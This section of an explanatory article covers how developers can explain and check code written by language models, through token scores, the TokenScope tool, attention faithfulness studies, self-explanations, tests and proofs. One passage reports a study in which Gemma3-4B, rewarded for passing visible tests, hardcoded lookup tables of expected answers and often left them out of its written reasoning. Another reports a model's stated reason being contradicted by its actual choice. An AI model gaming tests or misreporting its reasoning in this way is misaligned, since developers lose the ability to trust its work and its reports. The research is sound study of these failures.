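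The `generate_integers` example compares the tokens `(a` and `(min` after `range`. An earlier `(a` in the text got a high positive score, so the small model may have been copying a familiar pattern. The same token contributed much less in the larger Qwen3-8B.

Tan and colleagues judged that the input scores alone were enough to identify what had gone wrong in most of the EvalPlus failures they analysed. Usually the model had given too little weight to relevant tokens, often while giving too much to irrelevant ones. They also tested the scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens, and found that masking about two was enough, on average, to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

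Tan and colleagues analyzed only 19.6% of the 270 EvalPlus failures, or about 53. They kept a failure only if they could identify the first wrong token and replacing it led to a correct program. A program based on a misunderstanding of the whole task may have no such token.

The method also requires the developer to know a correct token in advance, so it can help them investigate a known mistake but not decide whether to accept a new program. The replacement is easier to check than the scores, because a developer can change `(a` to `(min`, let the model continue, and run the second example.

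### TokenScope: attention as one display among several

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) lets developers make such replacements interactively. A developer can click on a generated token, see alternatives to which the model gave a high probability, choose one, and have the model continue from there. The tool keeps the original and new versions side by side. It also shows each token's probability and can average these probabilities over expressions, statements or lines.

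A low probability can direct a developer to a doubtful line, but it doesn't necessarily mean the line is wrong. A model may split its probability between `num` and `i` as a variable name, where either is fine, and give `range(a` a very high probability.

TokenScope also displays attention weights, although Esmaeili and Fard call attention alone "an incomplete proxy" for a model's confidence or decisions. Their "attention mass" for a token is the sum of the attention it receives from all later tokens in a head, divided by the number of tokens minus one. They interpret it as the token's continuing influence on later choices, which again assumes that attention measures influence.

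The formula also favours early tokens. In an output of 100 tokens, the 91st has only nine successors, so its attention mass can't exceed 9/99, or 0.09, however strongly they attend to it. Dividing by the number of later tokens instead would remove this bias.

Replacing a token gives a developer a definite test, but the attention display has the same weaknesses as any other attention map. Esmaeili and Fard report no user study. The tool needs access to a model's probabilities and attention weights, so it can't explain most closed models.

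### Does attention work better in decoder-only models?

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares attention with other methods on Llama and Mistral models. The four tasks, none of which involved code, were judging film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions, explaining events in stories and continuing biographies.

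Two measures randomly blank out tokens, with probabilities that depend on the explanation's scores. The first measures how well the model's prediction is preserved when important tokens are more likely to remain, and the second measures how much it changes when those tokens are more likely to be blanked out.

Earlier versions of these measures gave better results to methods that assign high scores to many tokens. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17, so random scores got the better result (0.132 against 0.052). Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. The table shows averages over the five datasets, and higher is better.

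| Model | Important tokens | Last-layer attention | Random scores | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Stay | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.505 |
| | Go | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.919 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Stay | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.467 |
| | Go | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.520 |
| Llama, 70 billion | Stay | 0.619 | 0.510 | 0.619 |
| | Go | 0.416 | 0.377 | 0.420 |

Attention was close to the best method in most rows and the best in one. It did worse than random scores only in the row for the smaller Llama model, because of the yes-or-no question dataset. The results on that dataset were several times larger than on the other tasks, so they dominate the average. Without them, attention would average 0.567 and random scores 0.502.

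Huang and Chan also repeated the test with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that a missing token's share of attention could not pass to the others. Several methods consistently beat attention in this version, and Huang and Chan call attention "lacking" as an explanation. But the gap was small for the smaller Llama model, at 0.569 for attention and 0.584 for the best method when important tokens stayed.

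These results are more favorable to attention than many older results, but they are averages over many texts. A developer with one program still can't tell whether its attention map is one of the good ones. Blanked tokens are also unlike anything in normal text, so the validity condition remains a concern.

### Can the model simply say why?

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Sarkar argues that the answer is not a report of how the model produced its output:

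1. The model produces an output, such as a program.
2. When someone asks for a reason, the model writes it by predicting one token after another, as it did for the program.
3. A report of the mechanism would have to draw on the parameters, internal values or training data behind the program.
4. The model has no access to this information while it writes the reason.
5. The reason therefore can't reflect the mechanism, accurately or otherwise.

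Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe. He intends the argument to hold even if the user asks for the program and the reason in the same prompt.

Step 4 is too strong for a Transformer within one conversation. While the model writes its reason, it attends to key and value vectors for the program's tokens, and these vectors are part of the computation that produced the program. The model therefore has access to some of the relevant information, but nothing guarantees that it uses this information to give an honest account.

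Step 5 doesn't follow either. A model could describe its own behaviour correctly without inspecting itself, as an observer can. We therefore need experiments to test whether a stated reason is faithful.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's stated reasons help other models predict its behaviour. The other models predicted its answer to an altered question, with or without seeing the first model's reason for its original answer. For the best models, the reasons corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence against Sarkar's strongest claim, but most of the wrong predictions remained. In one dilemma about pedestrians, a model's choice contradicted its stated reason once the pedestrians' genders were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading reason for the same question.

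A model can also suggest an edit meant to change its own decision, and a user can test whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often suggested edits that worked. Guiding the models with rationales made their edits smaller and closer to what people considered important, but less likely to work. A more convincing explanation may therefore be a less accurate account of the model's behavior.

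*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) takes up Sarkar's argument and objects that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit such reasons, partly because a model can produce different answers from the same input. Repeating each run can account for much of this variation. Suppose a model's output gives the second example as the reason for using `min`. A developer can generate the program 20 times with the example and 20 times without it, then compare how often `min` appears. If it appears equally often, the example probably wasn't needed.

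None of these three studies is specific to code. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes an experiment with programs written by the language model Gemma3-4B. The researchers rewarded the model for passing tests it could see. Many of its programs contained a lookup table of the expected answers instead of solving the task, so they passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

The model wrote out its reasoning before each program. After ordinary training, this text often contained only general remarks about debugging and did not mention the lookup table. Three modified training methods made the model mention the table more often, though they did not necessarily stop it from using one. The result supports Sarkar's warning, but it also shows that the honesty of written reasoning depends on training and isn't fixed by the design of language models.

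Sarkar thinks written reasons can still be useful. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula mainly needs to know what the formula does, and the model's internal workings may only confuse them. A statement such as "the loop starts at the smaller number" is useful if it is true of the program, regardless of why the model wrote it. Sarkar also recommends using a separate, deterministic tool to generate descriptions from the program, which would identify a lookup table as such.

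### Tests, crashes and proofs

A developer can also ignore the model's workings and examine what the program does. Here are four possible programs for `generate_integers`, with the three examples from the description and one further test, for which the right answer is [4, 6]:

| Program | (2, 8) | (8, 2) | (10, 14) | (4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops from `a` to `b` and keeps even digits | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
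| Loops from the smaller to the larger number and keeps all even numbers | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Looks up the three examples and otherwise returns an empty list | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Loops from the smaller to the larger number and keeps even digits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A failing test shows that the program and the expected result disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues often missed incorrect assertions. If the expected result comes from the task description, as in the first two rows, the program is almost certainly wrong.

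Passing tests prove much less. The third program passes every example the model could see, as many of Gemma's programs did. Tests the model has not seen are better evidence, so a developer should withhold some from the model. If the model writes the tests itself, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the program.

Even a test that once exposed a flaw can pass on code that still violates the requirement. Suppose a model tries to repair `greet` by changing the limit from 64 to 32. The check now rejects the 40-character name that used to overflow the buffer, so a test with that name passes. But the check still accepts a name of exactly 32 characters, and `strcpy` then writes 33 bytes into a 32-byte buffer.

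A memory checker would report this overflow without an expected result, because writing past the end of a buffer is wrong whatever the function is for. Developers can therefore search automatically for inputs that cause an overflow by running the program on thousands of random or systematically varied inputs. An input that triggers the report proves that the repair is incomplete. If the search finds nothing, the repair may still be incomplete, because the search may never have tried a name of 32 characters.

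A machine-checked proof covers every input. Someone states a property in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms each step of an argument that the program has it. For `greet`, the property could be that every name of length $n$ that reaches `strcpy` satisfies

$$n+1\le 32$$

The proof is easy if the limit is 31 but impossible if it is 32, because a 32-character name breaks the rule.

The proof does not show that the property is the right one. A version of `greet` that returns immediately would never overflow the buffer, but it would never log a name either. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the property "every number in the result is an even digit between `a` and `b`". The property must also require the result to include every such digit. If the property is about even numbers instead of even digits, the second program in the table could be proved correct, although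 it fails the third example.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. The proof for `greet` assumes that `name` ends with a zero byte, so a caller that passes text without one could still cause an overflow. A developer can leave the proof's steps to the checker but has to read the statement and its assumptions and compare them with what the program is supposed to do.
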